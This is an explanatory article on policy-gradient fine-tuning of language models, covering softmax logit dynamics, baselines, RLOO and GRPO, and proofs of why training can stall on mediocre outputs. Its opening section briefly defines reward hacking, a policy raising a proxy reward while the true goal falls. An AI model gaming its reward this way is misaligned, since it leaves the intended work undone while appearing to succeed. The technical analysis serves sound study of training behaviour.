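# Policy-gradient fine-tuning under sampling noise and learned reward models: when training stalls on mediocre outputs

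## How policy-gradient fine-tuning works and where noise and error enter

Policy-gradient fine-tuning is a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a language model after its initial training. The model generates outputs for a prompt, a reward function scores each output, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use it to fit models to human preferences and to improve them at mathematics and programming, where a rule or a set of tests can check the answer.

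Policy-gradient fine-tuning pushes the average reward up, but it may not find the best output. Suppose a model often gives a passable answer to some prompt and very rarely an excellent one. Training could make the excellent answer more likely, or it could make the passable answer nearly certain and then improve very slowly for a long time. The outcome depends on how each update weighs an output's quality against how common the output already is.

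### The policy and its two rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of a whole output is the product of its token probabilities. The reward usually arrives only when the output is complete. For that reason Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, treat the entire output as a single action. A policy, in this sense, is a probability distribution over complete outputs for a given prompt. In the simplest mathematical version each possible output y has its own adjustable number, its logit θ_y, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

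π(y) = exp(θ_y) / Σ_z exp(θ_z)

The probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of one output lowers the total probability of the others. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected reward, V = Σ_y π(y) r(y), which is the average reward over the policy's outputs.

The symbol r can refer to two different rewards. The ground truth reward expresses what the developers want, but they can seldom write it down, so training uses a proxy reward. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) count even supposedly verifiable rewards as proxies, because a checker for mathematics typically reads only the final answer, and unit tests for code cover only some of the ways a program can fail. Where the proxy and ground truth diverge, training can raise the proxy while the ground truth falls, which is called reward hacking. A wrong reward can also change the speed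 of training without causing reward hacking.

For qualities that no rule can check, the proxy is a reward model, which developers learn from comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual recipe. Annotators see two outputs for the same prompt and choose one. A language model with a small extra layer then assigns each output a score, and the Bradley–Terry model of preference links scores to choices:

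P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Annotators should be equally likely to prefer either of two outputs with equal scores, and should prefer the higher-scoring output about 88% of the time when the gap is 2. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the collected pairs. This loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and the reward model's zero point is arbitrary.

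The scores inherit the noise in the comparisons, and they may also be least reliable on the outputs scored during fine-tuning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that these outputs come only from the current policy. They can differ a good deal from the outputs on which a benchmark measured the reward model's accuracy.

### The logit update

With separate logits the direction of training follows in a few lines. Raising θ_y slightly changes π(y) at the rate π(y)(1 − π(y)), and it changes the probability of every other output z at the rate −π(z)π(y). Putting these rates into the expected reward gives

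∂V/∂θ_y = π(y) r(y) − π(y) Σ_z π(z) r(z) = π(y) [r(y) − V]

The bracket is the advantage A(y), the output's reward minus the policy's current average. Under gradient flow, which means training with exact gradients in the limit of infinitely small steps, each logit therefore moves at the rate

dθ_y/dt = π(y) A(y)

that is, probability times advantage.

Shang and colleagues run simulations in which the best output has reward 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. With just three outputs, one at each reward, and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.79, the average reward is −0.62. The best output has a larger advantage than the mediocre one, 1.62 against 1.42. But a logit's speed is the advantage multiplied by the output's probability, so the mediocre output's logit rises at 0.284 and the best output's at 0.016, a difference of more than seventeen times.

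In a softmax, an output's probability rises only if its logit grows faster than the probability-weighted average across all outputs, so an output can become less likely even while its logit rises. Suppose the mediocre output has reached a probability of 0.6 while the best output is still at 0.01. The best output's logit keeps growing at a rate of 0.009, but the weighted average rate is now about 0.085, so the best output's probability falls. Proofs that training can stall around a mediocre output start from this effect.

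Here, as in Shang and colleagues' work, an output is mediocre if its ground truth reward is above the initial policy's expected reward but below the best available. The label therefore depends on the starting policy too. An answer that scores above a weak model's average may score below a stronger model's, and for the stronger model the answer's own term in the update lowers its probability from the start of training.

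### Estimating the update from samples

Summing over every output of a language model is infeasible, so practical algorithms estimate the gradient from outputs that the current policy generates. The simplest is REINFORCE, which Williams introduced in 1992. It samples an output and multiplies the gradient of that output's log-probability by its reward. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the resulting step when each output has its own logit. If the sampled output y has weight w, its logit moves by η(1 − π(y))w, where η is the step size, and the logit of every other output z moves by −ηπ(z)w. Averaged over all possible draws, the change in each logit is exactly η times the output's probability times its advantage, but a single step can point in a quite different direction.

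A baseline is a number b that the algorithm subtracts from the reward, so that w = r − b. As Lambert explains, subtracting it does not change the expected gradient. The probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's outputs, and multiplying it by a constant keeps the average at zero. The baseline does change how widely individual steps scatter around the expected gradient. Ahmadian and colleagues describe a baseline that takes little compute, the moving average of all rewards so far in training. A baseline close to V makes w an estimate of the advantage.

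This is where two senses of "positive" come apart. In the exact update only a positive advantage raises a logit through the output's own term, and shifting every reward by the same amount has no effect, since V shifts too. In a sampled update without a baseline, any output with positive reward goes up when the policy happens to draw it, even one well below average. Add 2 to the three rewards in the example, making them 3, 2.8 and 1. The exact update stays as it was, yet a single draw of the worst output now raises its logit where before it would have lowered it. Over many draws the errors cancel. Over a few they need not, and with a reward model the sign of the raw score was arbitrary to begin with. (The definition of a mediocre output rests on advantage. An output does not qualify merely because its score is above zero.)

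REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples K outputs for the same prompt and uses the mean reward of the other K − 1 as each output's baseline. If four outputs score 0.8, −1, −1 and −1, the first has a baseline of −1 and an estimated advantage of 1.8, while each of the others has a baseline of −0.4 and an estimated advantage of −0.6. The estimate stays unbiased because an output's own reward never enters its baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues found this baseline much more effective than the moving average, but it requires more sampling per step.

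*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), using groups of 64 outputs. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The mean includes the output's own reward, which is harmless because, as *Le Critique* (2026) notes, it only multiplies the RLOO advantage by (K − 1)/K, where K is the group size. The division has a larger effect, and *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds that it biases the estimate in a way that depends on the policy. If 63 outputs score 0.8 and one scores 1, the division raises the best output's advantage from about 0.2 to about 7.9. Some variants drop the division, but Lambert notes that this reduces the weight on prompts where only a few samples succeed. The bias might help a policy concentrated near a mediocre output, provided the group contains a better one.

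In a toy model with three possible actions, the research group Geodesic writes the RLOO update in the same form as the exact one, but replaces the output's probability with its share of the sampled group, and V with the group mean. The main difference sampling makes is that, when each output has its own logit, the update doesn't move the logit of an output absent from the group. An output with probability 0.01 appears in about 4% of groups of four and 47% of groups of 64, while one with probability one in a million almost never appears, even in a group of 64. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) accordingly describes training in two stages. The policy first shifts towards tokens that are already likely and well rewarded, and later towards rarer, better ones after it has occasionally sampled them.

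The group mean is also noisy. *CoRPO* (2025) stresses that it is a finite-sample estimate of the expected reward, so an output's advantage depends on which other outputs the policy happened to draw. In a group scoring 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, the three mediocre outputs get a negative advantage and training makes them less likely, even if 0.8 is far above the policy's true average. This sampling noise can help or hurt the best output.

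Many training runs subtract a KL penalty from the expected reward. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the one it started from. Setting β to zero leaves plain REINFORCE, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Ahmadian and colleagues include the penalty in the reward, which becomes r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). This lowers the reward for outputs that are more likely under the policy than under the reference and raises it for outputs that are less likely. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead. Both methods discourage the policy from concentrating on one mediocre output, but they also keep it near a reference under which the best output was rare. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial with learned reward models, because text loses coherence without it, whereas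 Lambert reports that many reasoning runs switch it off.

### What the basic proofs leave out

The basic proofs about mediocre outputs assume exact gradients, a correct reward, and separate outputs, meaning that no output's term in the update changes another output's logit. None of these three assumptions holds in practice. The proofs also require a finite set of outputs, which can be any size.

Training estimates the gradient from sampled outputs because there are too many possible outputs to compute it exactly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^470 possible outputs of 100 tokens, and each training step uses a few or a few dozen per prompt. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the resulting noise matters less for language models than it did in older reinforcement learning, because a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step. They tested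 this with PPO, an algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards and has a setting that trades noise against bias. The noisiest and least biased setting reached the highest reward. This is good evidence that the updates are steady enough to raise the average reward, but little evidence about whether training ever samples a rare best output. The same concentration of probability makes some good outputs rare.

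In practice, training uses a learned reward model or an incomplete check instead of a correct reward, so updates to the policy use advantages computed from that proxy. If the proxy scores a poor output above the current average, the output can gain probability just as a truly mediocre one does. A decent output that the proxy scores too low can stop gaining probability.

In a neural network, all outputs share the same parameters. Shang and colleagues go one step in this direction with linear softmax policies, in which every output y has a feature vector φ(y) and its logit is the inner product of φ(y) with the parameters. The update to y's logit then contains its own term, π(y)A(y) times the squared length of φ(y), plus a term π(z)A(z)⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ for every other output z. Raising the logit of a mediocre answer therefore also raises the logit of an excellent one if their features are similar,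 and lowers it if their features point in opposite directions. The formula above, probability times advantage, is the special case in which all the feature vectors are perpendicular and have length one. Shang and colleagues also prove their results for one prompt at a time, while real training mixes thousands of prompts that update the same parameters.

Evidence on whether training still stalls under these changes comes from proofs, simulations and experiments on language models. Proofs give certainty about idealised policies, and simulations of such policies can add or remove sampling noise while holding everything else fixed. Experiments on language models include all the complications at once, which makes causes harder to separate, and those with learned rewards often have to use a second reward model in place of the ground truth.

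## Proofs with exact gradients: why a mediocre output can win first

### A worked example with five outputs

Suppose a policy has five possible outputs for one prompt, each with its own logit. The best output has reward 1 and starts at probability 0.05. A mediocre output has reward 0.8 and starts at 0.5, and three bad outputs with reward −1 split the remaining 0.45 equally. The average reward is 0.05 + 0.4 − 0.45 = 0, so each output's advantage equals its reward.

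| Output | Probability | Advantage | Logit speed | Change in probability per unit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | −0.004 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | +0.133 |
| Each bad output | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 | −0.043 |

The last column comes from comparing each logit's speed with the probability-weighted average speed, which is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.45 × 0.15 = 0.135. The best output's logit rises at only 0.05, which is 0.085 below the average, so its probability changes at 0.05 × (−0.085), or about −0.004. It becomes less likely even though it has the largest advantage of the five. The average reward still rises at 0.23 per unit time, so someone watching only that average would not notice the problem.

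The best output's probability falls at first from any starting value up to roughly 0.15, not just from 0.05, if the mediocre output still starts at 0.5 and the bad outputs share the rest.

This kind of stall requires at least three levels of reward, with some probability on the lowest. The bad outputs keep the average reward below 0.8, which gives the mediocre output a positive advantage. With only the best and the mediocre output, the average would lie between 0.8 and 1, so the mediocre output would be below average and the best output would gain probability from the start.

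The result also depends on the mediocre output's score. Suppose the reward wrongly gave that output −1 as well. The average reward would start at −0.9, and only the best output would score above it. The best output's probability would rise at about 0.006 per unit time, so training would move toward it sooner than with the correct reward.

### Slow escape from a concentrated policy

Researchers observed this slow training before they could explain how a policy gets into it. In *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) trained softmax policies with exact gradients on problems with six actions and random rewards, in 20 runs of 30,000 steps each. From some starting points, the policy soon put 99% of its probability on the best action. From others, it stayed close to always choosing a worse action and needed many orders of magnitude more steps. They called the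 regions that cause this slowdown "softmax gravity wells". Each surrounds a corner, meaning a policy that puts all its probability on one action.

Their theorem concerns the time needed to leave such a region. Suppose the best output starts with probability p and its reward exceeds the second-best reward by Δ. For any step size up to 1, there is a starting policy from which training can't escape a suboptimal corner before step C/(Δp), where C is a positive constant. (Training has escaped once the average reward stays within 0.9Δ of the best reward.) Halving p doubles this minimum time.

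They checked the dependence on p in problems where every action except the best had the same reward, and the escape time did grow in proportion to 1/p. But with only two levels of reward, the best action's probability rises throughout, so the delay they measured comes only from that action's rarity at the start. Attraction to a mediocre output is a further effect that makes the best output even rarer than it was initially.

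Mei and colleagues observed that effect. In an example with rewards 0.2, 0.9 and 1, they plotted a region around the policy that always picks the second-best action, and in that region the best action's probability falls. But as Shang and colleagues point out, Mei and colleagues analyzed only policies that already put high probability on a suboptimal output. They did not establish when, or how far, training concentrates a policy on such an output in the first place.

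A condition for the fall near the corner appears in Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. With three outputs and nearly all probability on the mediocre one, the best output's logit grows at least as fast as the mediocre one's only if

π(best) / π(bad) ≥ (r(mediocre) − r(bad)) / (2 [r(best) − r(mediocre)])

For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the right-hand side is 1.8/0.4 = 4.5. The best output must therefore be 4.5 times as likely as the bad one before it starts to gain on the mediocre one, and this ratio rises as the mediocre reward approaches the best. If several bad outputs share the same reward, their combined probability replaces π(bad). In the five-output example, the best output begins at one ninth of the bad outputs' combined probability, although that policy is still some way from the corner.

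Mei and Osband also ran a case with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Although the worst output started with most of the probability, exact-gradient training moved toward always choosing the mediocre output, and took more than 7,000 iterations to escape.

Both papers propose a different update. The 2020 paper replaces the softmax with an "escort transform", π(y) = |θ_y|^k / Σ_z |θ_z|^k with k ≥ 1. The factor π(y) in the gradient then becomes π(y)^(1−1/k), which is larger for rare outputs and doesn't depend on the probability at all when k = 1. However, the guarantee weakens as the number of outputs K grows, because the bound on the remaining shortfall contains K^(1/k). When k = 1, this factor is K itself, so the guarantee is useless for a short text with 10^470 possible outputs.

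The 2026 paper keeps the softmax and reweights the outputs' terms in the gradient so that rare outputs with negative advantage count for little. In the limiting version, all outputs with negative advantage drop out. Without them, the update loses most of its tendency to favor the mediocre output, and the paper proves an escape time that grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the mediocre output's probability and the best output's. That is a large improvement if the best output is moderately rare. However, the proof requires the best output to hold at least 1/K of the probability outside the corner, and the bound is proportional to K. A best output of probability p can meet this requirement only if K is large enough, and the guaranteed time is then at least of order 1/p again.

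### The theorem on attraction to mediocre outputs

Shang and colleagues address the question the 2020 paper left open. Their Theorem 1 is a short version of the result, and Theorem 2 gives the full conditions. The rewards have the same structure as in the worked example, with one best output, one mediocre output with a reward above zero, and any finite number of bad outputs that share a single reward of zero or less. Each output has its own logit, and training follows gradient flow.

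The theorem compares two training runs that start from the same policy. One maximises the ground truth reward, and the other maximises a proxy that differs only in giving the mediocre output the same low reward as the bad ones. Both runs are timed until the average ground truth reward comes within ε of the best reward. Because ε is smaller than the gap between the best and the mediocre reward, a policy that settles on the mediocre output doesn't reach this target.

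In the run on the ground truth, the proof first shows that the bad outputs lose probability while the average reward is below the mediocre reward. It then shows by contradiction that the best output loses probability too. Suppose the best output's probability stopped falling for the first time at some moment. Until then, the best output would only have become less likely and the mediocre output only more likely, so the mediocre output's contribution to the average logit speed would still outweigh the growth of the best output's own logit. The best output's probability would therefore still be falling, which is a contradiction. This argument holds until the average reward is extremely close to the mediocre reward.

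Next comes the question of how far the best output falls. The proof ties its probability to the probability left over outside the mediocre output:

d ln π(best) ≤ (1/7) · d ln(1 − π(mediocre))

Each time the leftover probability shrinks by a factor of 128, the best output's probability at least halves. By applying this bound repeatedly, Shang and colleagues find that the mediocre output's probability reaches at least 1 minus a constant times p^(14/13) before the best output's probability can begin to recover.

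The last step bounds the time needed to escape the corner. Let x be the probability not on the dominant output. Near the corner, the gradient is at most proportional to x, because outputs with almost no probability contribute almost nothing and the dominant output's reward is almost exactly the average. The growth rate of x is at most a constant times x², so x needs time at least of order 1/x₀ to grow large from a small value x₀. Since x₀ is of order p^(14/13), the run on the ground truth takes at least a constant times p^(−14/13).

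The proof for the altered reward is much shorter. Only the best output ever has an above-average reward, so its probability rises from the start, at a rate of at least a constant times π(best)². Starting from p, it gets close to 1 in time at most a constant times p^(−1). As p shrinks, p^(−14/13) grows faster than p^(−1), so the difference between the two times becomes arbitrarily large.

Shang and colleagues note that the run that stalls starts with higher reward variance than the other run. In the worked example, the starting variance is 0.82 under the ground truth and 0.19 when the mediocre output scores −1. Razin and colleagues had shown that training is slow when the rewards of the starting policy's outputs barely vary, but comparing these two rewards by starting variance would rank them the wrong way round. In the stalled run, the variance collapses during training as the policy comes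 to produce almost nothing but the mediocre output. By the time that output has probability 0.999, with the rest on bad outputs, the variance is about 0.003.

### How strong the theorem is

The difference can grow without limit as p shrinks, but only slowly, since the ratio of the two bounds grows as p^(−1/13). Ignoring constants, p must fall to 10^(−13) before the lower bound on the stalled run is ten times the upper bound on the other.

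The theorem proves that the gap exists in the limit, but because of its constants it gives no usable estimate of the gap for any training run that could finish. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, and with ε at about 0.13, the value most favourable to the theorem, the lower bound on the stalled run's time exceeds the upper bound on the other run's time only when p is below roughly 10^(−77). At the largest p that the theorem allows for these rewards, the stalled run takes at least about 400 units of time and the other takes at most about 110 million, so the bounds don't show which run is faster.

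The conditions on the starting policy are demanding as well. The bad outputs together may hold at most 0.1 times the mediocre reward, and the best output must be very rare, so about 90% or more of the starting probability has to be on the mediocre output. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the conditions work out as follows:

- the best output starts below 9.8 × 10^(−7), or about one in a million
- the bad outputs together start with between 4% and 8%
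- the mediocre output therefore starts with between 92% and 96%

The average reward then starts between about 0.66 and 0.73, close to the mediocre 0.8. The worked example is far outside these limits, since its best output is some 50,000 times too likely and its bad outputs have 45% of the probability. The limits matter for the question left over from 2020, because the theorem shows only that a policy already concentrated on a mediocre output becomes much more concentrated while the best output loses probability. The proof still doesn't cover how a policy gets to 92% from 50% or 5%.

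Most of these limits come from the method of proof. The simplest example is the theorem's requirement that the mediocre reward be positive and the bad rewards be zero or negative. Rewards of 0.4, 0.2 and −0.6 meet it. Subtracting 0.3 from each gives 0.1, −0.1 and −0.9, which don't, but every advantage stays the same, so gradient flow follows the same path.

The phenomenon also occurs when the 90% requirement isn't met. In the worked example, the best output's probability starts to fall with the mediocre output at 50%, and Mei and Osband's run went to the suboptimal corner from 5%. Simulations by Shang and colleagues, covered in a later section, also stall from starting points that the theorem excludes.

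The exponent 14/13 is another product of the proof, which replaces several quantities with rough bounds on the way to the factor 1/7. A leading-order calculation, less than a proof but easy to check, suggests how much this gives away. Close to the mediocre corner, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, let s be the best output's probability and b the probability of a single bad output. Then

d ln s / dt ≈ 0.4 s − 1.8 b

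d ln b / dt ≈ 0.2 s − 3.6 b

While s is much smaller than b, log s falls half as fast as log b, so s shrinks in proportion to the square root of b. It stops shrinking when s = 4.5b, the same condition as in the previous section. The lowest value of s is therefore of order p², and the escape time is of order p^(−2) rather than p^(−14/13). For p = 10^(−6) and a bad output starting at 6%, the escape time is roughly 10^11 units, compared with a few hundred thousand if the mediocre output scores −1.

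More bad outputs make the stall longer. If three equally likely bad outputs have the same combined probability as a single one, each has a smaller logit speed than the single one would, so they disappear more slowly and hold the average down for longer. The same calculation then gives an escape time of order p^(−4). Shang and colleagues' proof doesn't capture this difference, because it bounds the bad outputs' effect by that of a single output with their combined probability.

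So in the idealised setting, the theorem probably understates how long the stall lasts by a wide margin. This doesn't automatically carry over to language models, because the estimates assume exact gradients and separate logits. A time of 10^11 units describes a policy that in practice would never have sampled its best output.

### Why the stall ends

In this setting, a policy that stalls near a mediocre output does not stay there permanently. The best output's advantage is always positive, since the average reward cannot exceed the highest reward, and the advantage of an output with the lowest reward is always negative. The best output's logit therefore always gains on the bad outputs' logits, even while the best output's probability is falling. In the worked example, the ratio of the best output's probability to the bad outputs' combined probability starts at one ninth. Once the policy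 is near the corner and this ratio has passed 4.5, the best output gains on the mediocre one. When the ratio passes 9, the average reward rises above 0.8, and the mediocre output's own term begins to push its logit down.

Exact-gradient training with a small enough constant step size converges to the optimal policy for any finite set of outputs and any softmax starting policy with a separate logit for each output. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a survey, attributes the proof to Agarwal and colleagues. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) showed that after t steps the shortfall from the best reward is at most a constant times 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best output has at any point in training.

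The guarantee depends heavily on c, the lowest probability the best output reaches during training. If c is 0.05, then 1/c² is 400. If c is 10^(−6), then 1/c² is 10^12, and the guarantee is uninformative until training has run for about that many steps. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) describes the rate as having "poor constant dependence". Shang and colleagues add that attraction to mediocre outputs can make c arbitrarily small. The theorem is therefore compatible with a stall, and a deeper stall means a smaller c.

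The delay can be even longer in problems with many successive decisions. The same survey reports examples in which softmax policy gradient needs exponential time or more just to bring the shortfall below a fixed constant. Those examples involve long chains of states. The proofs about single complete outputs don't depend on these examples or rule out similar delays in language models.

Eventual convergence depends on each output having its own logit. For outputs that share features, Shang and colleagues construct a case where the average reward never reaches even the mediocre level.

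## Proofs with sampled gradients: what noise adds and what it removes

### The average step

Sampling leaves the average update unchanged, so the pull towards outputs that are already likely survives. For REINFORCE with one draw per step and a constant baseline b, averaging the step in y's logit over all possible draws gives

E[change in θ_y] = ηπ(y) [(r(y) − b) − Σ_z π(z)(r(z) − b)] = ηπ(y) [r(y) − V]

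The baseline cancels on average, so the expected sampled update equals the exact update. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) shows that this also holds when the reward itself is random.

Single steps can look nothing like the average. Take the five-output example again, with the best output at 0.05, the mediocre one at 0.5 and three bad ones sharing the rest. The average reward there is 0, so let the baseline be 0 too, and let η be 1, which is a large step. The exact update lowers the log of the ratio π(best)/π(mediocre) by 0.35. The sampled update does one of three things:

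- with probability 5% it draws the best output, and the ratio grows 4.3-fold
- with probability 50% it draws the mediocre output, and the ratio shrinks to 0.64 of its value
- with probability 45% it draws a bad output, and the ratio again shrinks to 0.64 of its value

The logs of these factors average to −0.35, as they should. But after the lucky draw the best output's probability is about 0.16, and from that new policy even the exact update would raise it. In the other 95% of runs, the best output has lost about a third of its odds against the mediocre one. Two runs from the same start can therefore diverge at the first draw. The sampled update matches the exact one on average only for the next step from a given policy. The average of many runs need not follow the exact-gradient path, because each run's next step depends on the policy its own draws have produced.

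### When early draws decide the outcome

Natural policy gradient is the most extreme case of this dependence. It measures the size of a step by how much the policy's distribution changes, instead of by how much its parameters change. With separate logits and exact gradients, the factor π(y) drops out of the update and each logit rises in proportion to its output's reward. A best output with reward 1 then becomes more likely relative to a mediocre one with reward 0.8 from the first step, however rare the best output is. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* proves that the shortfall from the best reward shrinks exponentially, compared with 1/t for plain policy gradient, which suggests that natural policy gradient would avoid the stall if gradients were exact.

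With sampled gradients, training can fail permanently. The algorithm receives the reward of only the output it drew, and it divides that output's step by the output's probability to keep the average update correct. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) study two outputs with rewards 1 and 0 and a fixed baseline b below zero. The worse output's reward minus the baseline is then positive, so every draw of that output makes it more likely. They prove that, for any fixed step size, training has a positive probability of drawing the worse output forever.

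An infinite run of bad draws can have positive probability. Suppose both outputs start at probability 0.5, with b = −1 and a step size of 1. The first draw is the worse output with probability 0.5. Drawing it raises its probability to 0.88, and drawing it again raises that to 0.96, then 0.985, 0.994 and so on. The product 0.5 × 0.88 × 0.96 × 0.985 × … converges to about 0.41, so in about 41% of runs training never draws the better output. Chung and colleagues simulated training with b = −1, making 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs ended on the worse output.

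Chung and colleagues show that high variance doesn't fully explain why training can converge to a worse output. Dividing by small probabilities does produce very large steps, but they find different outcomes for baselines with equal variance. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline with its minimum at some b*, so b* + ε and b* − ε give equally noisy steps. In the two-output problem, the policy has a positive probability of converging to the worse output if the baseline is more than 1 below b*. If the baseline is more than 1 above b*, the policy comes arbitrarily close to always choosing the better output, although they don't prove that it stays there. If the baseline is less than 1 from b*, the policy converges to the better output in probability.

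Their three-output experiment is more relevant to mediocre outputs. The rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0, and the starting probabilities are about 0.006, 0.12 and 0.88, so the output with reward 0.7 is mediocre in the sense used here. They plotted 15 runs for each baseline. Some runs ended on the mediocre output with the minimum-variance baseline b*, and some did with a baseline half a unit below it. With a baseline half a unit above b*, every run reached the best output. They also prove that for this problem the minimum-variance baseline can lead to a suboptimal policy, while a noisier baseline leads to the best policy with probability one.

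The sign of the update explains this. When the policy samples the mediocre output, the update makes that output more likely if the baseline is below 0.7 and less likely if it is above 0.7. The average reward V also worked as a baseline in these runs, though convergence could be slow.

One remedy is to sample from a distribution other than the policy being trained. Chung and colleagues prove convergence in probability if every output keeps a large enough chance of being sampled at each step. This is feasible with three outputs but not with the 10^470 possible short texts.

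### Why plain policy gradient keeps sampling

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* turns the infinite product into a general test. If training drew the same output at every step and the probability left for all other outputs shrank like 1/t^κ, the exponent κ would be the algorithm's committal rate for that output. The chance of never drawing anything else is the product of 1 − (leftover probability) over all steps, which stays above zero exactly when the leftover probabilities have a finite sum. The sum of 1/t^κ is finite only for κ above 1. An algorithm with a committal rate above 1 on some suboptimal output can therefore get stuck on it forever, so convergence with probability one requires a rate of at most 1 on every suboptimal output.

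Natural policy gradient fails this test. With positive rewards and no baseline, drawing the same output y repeatedly raises its logit by at least a fixed amount each time, so the total probability of all other outputs shrinks exponentially and the committal rate is infinite. Plain softmax policy gradient multiplies each step by 1 − π(y), so the steps get smaller as y becomes near-certain. The probability of the other outputs then shrinks only like 1/t, and the committal rate is exactly 1. The factor 1 − π(y) slows escape from a near-deterministic policy, but it also keeps the other outputs' probability from shrinking so fast that training can no longer escape.

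The same paper proves that any algorithm that knows only the rewards of its own samples faces this trade-off. Either it converges to the best output with probability one, at a rate no better than 1/t, or it can converge faster but has a positive probability of never reaching the best output. The proofs assume noiseless rewards and cover any fixed number of draws per step, so a larger group doesn't eliminate natural policy gradient's chance of failure.

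RLOO uses a group baseline, so it makes no update when every output in the group has the same reward. A policy that keeps drawing one mediocre output therefore doesn't change, and its committal rate on that output is zero. This meets a necessary condition for convergence, which doesn't prove that the policy converges but does rule out this route to permanent failure.

### Convergence with probability one

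Two papers prove outright that plain policy gradient converges. Both assume that the set of outputs is finite, each output has its own logit, rewards are bounded, and no two outputs have the same mean reward. The algorithm draws one output per step and subtracts no baseline.

Mei and colleagues' 2023 proof needs a small constant step size that depends on the problem. Usual arguments about noisy gradients require the step size to shrink over time, since otherwise constant noise would eventually exceed the vanishing gradient. Here the noise vanishes too, because near a corner almost every draw is the dominant output, whose step is scaled by the near-zero factor 1 − π(y). Mei and colleagues prove that the variance falls fast enough for a constant step to work, that no output's probability decays faster than 1/t, and that the shortfall shrinks like C/t, where C depends on the starting policy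 and the rewards.

*Small steps no more* (2025) removes the condition on the step size, so any constant works. Its central lemma is that training draws at least two different outputs infinitely often. Suppose instead that only output i came up infinitely often. Then the probability of every other output, summed over the whole run, would be finite. This would keep all logits bounded, including i's, because i's steps are proportional to the total probability of the other outputs. But if the logits are bounded, every output's probability stays above some fixed positive number, so training would draw all of them infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption. With just two outputs, the lemma nearly finishes the proof, since the average step always favours the better one. Further arguments extend the proof to any finite number of outputs.

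A stall near a mediocre output therefore cannot last forever in this setting, with or without noise, but convergence with probability one can still take a very long time. One example has two outputs with rewards 1 and 0.8, no baseline, and a step size of 1. As long as only the mediocre output is drawn, the best output's probability x falls by about 1.6x² per draw, so after t draws it is about 1/(1.6t). The chance that the best output still hasn't appeared then falls like t^(−0.625). This goes to zero, so the best output eventually appears with probability one, but so slowly that the average waiting time is infinite. With a step size of 0.1, the chance falls like t^(−6.25) and the average is finite. *Small steps no more* gives the same guarantee for both step sizes.

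### How long convergence can take

Finite-time results usually bound the regret, the total reward lost over n draws compared with always choosing the best output. If regret grows like log n, the policy soon makes few mistakes, but if it grows in proportion to n, the policy keeps making them throughout the run.

*A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) bounds the expected regret over n draws from k possible outputs. Let Δ be the gap between the best and second-best rewards, and D the gap between the best and worst. If the step size η is at most Δ²/(120 D log(nk)), the expected regret is at most a constant times k log(k) log(n)/η. Rescaling the rewards 1, 0.8 and −1 to lie between 0 and 1 gives Δ = 0.1 and D = 1, so the step size for a run of a million draws can be at most about 0.0000056. Even if the hidden constant is 1, the bound exceeds the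 largest possible regret for runs shorter than about 11 million draws.

The larger limitation is that the proof starts with all outputs equally likely. Its main step shows that the best output then never becomes much less likely than any other. A fine-tuning run that might stall begins with the best output already much less likely than others, so this step does not apply.

Even from a uniform start, noise can produce a stall that exact gradients would not. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, replaces the separate steps with a continuous random process and considers one best output, one nearly as good, and a number of bad outputs that grows with log n. Without noise, the best output would lead throughout. With noisy rewards and a step size above a constant times Δ², the top two outputs are almost indistinguishable at first, and both gain probability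 as the bad ones lose it. Small random differences between the two then build up. By the time the bad outputs have gone, one of the two has nearly all the probability, with a fixed chance that it's the wrong one, and the regret is then proportional to n. The near-best output is a mediocre output in this example, and the bad outputs again cause much of the problem, because the push away from them raises whichever of the top two is ahead.

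This is the clearest theorem in which noise makes a stall worse. Lattimore believes but does not prove that the continuous process approximates real training well, and he doubts that the effect occurs with only three outputs. The theorem also places the noise in the reward for a given output. In language-model training, that reward is often fixed, and the noise comes from which outputs the policy samples.

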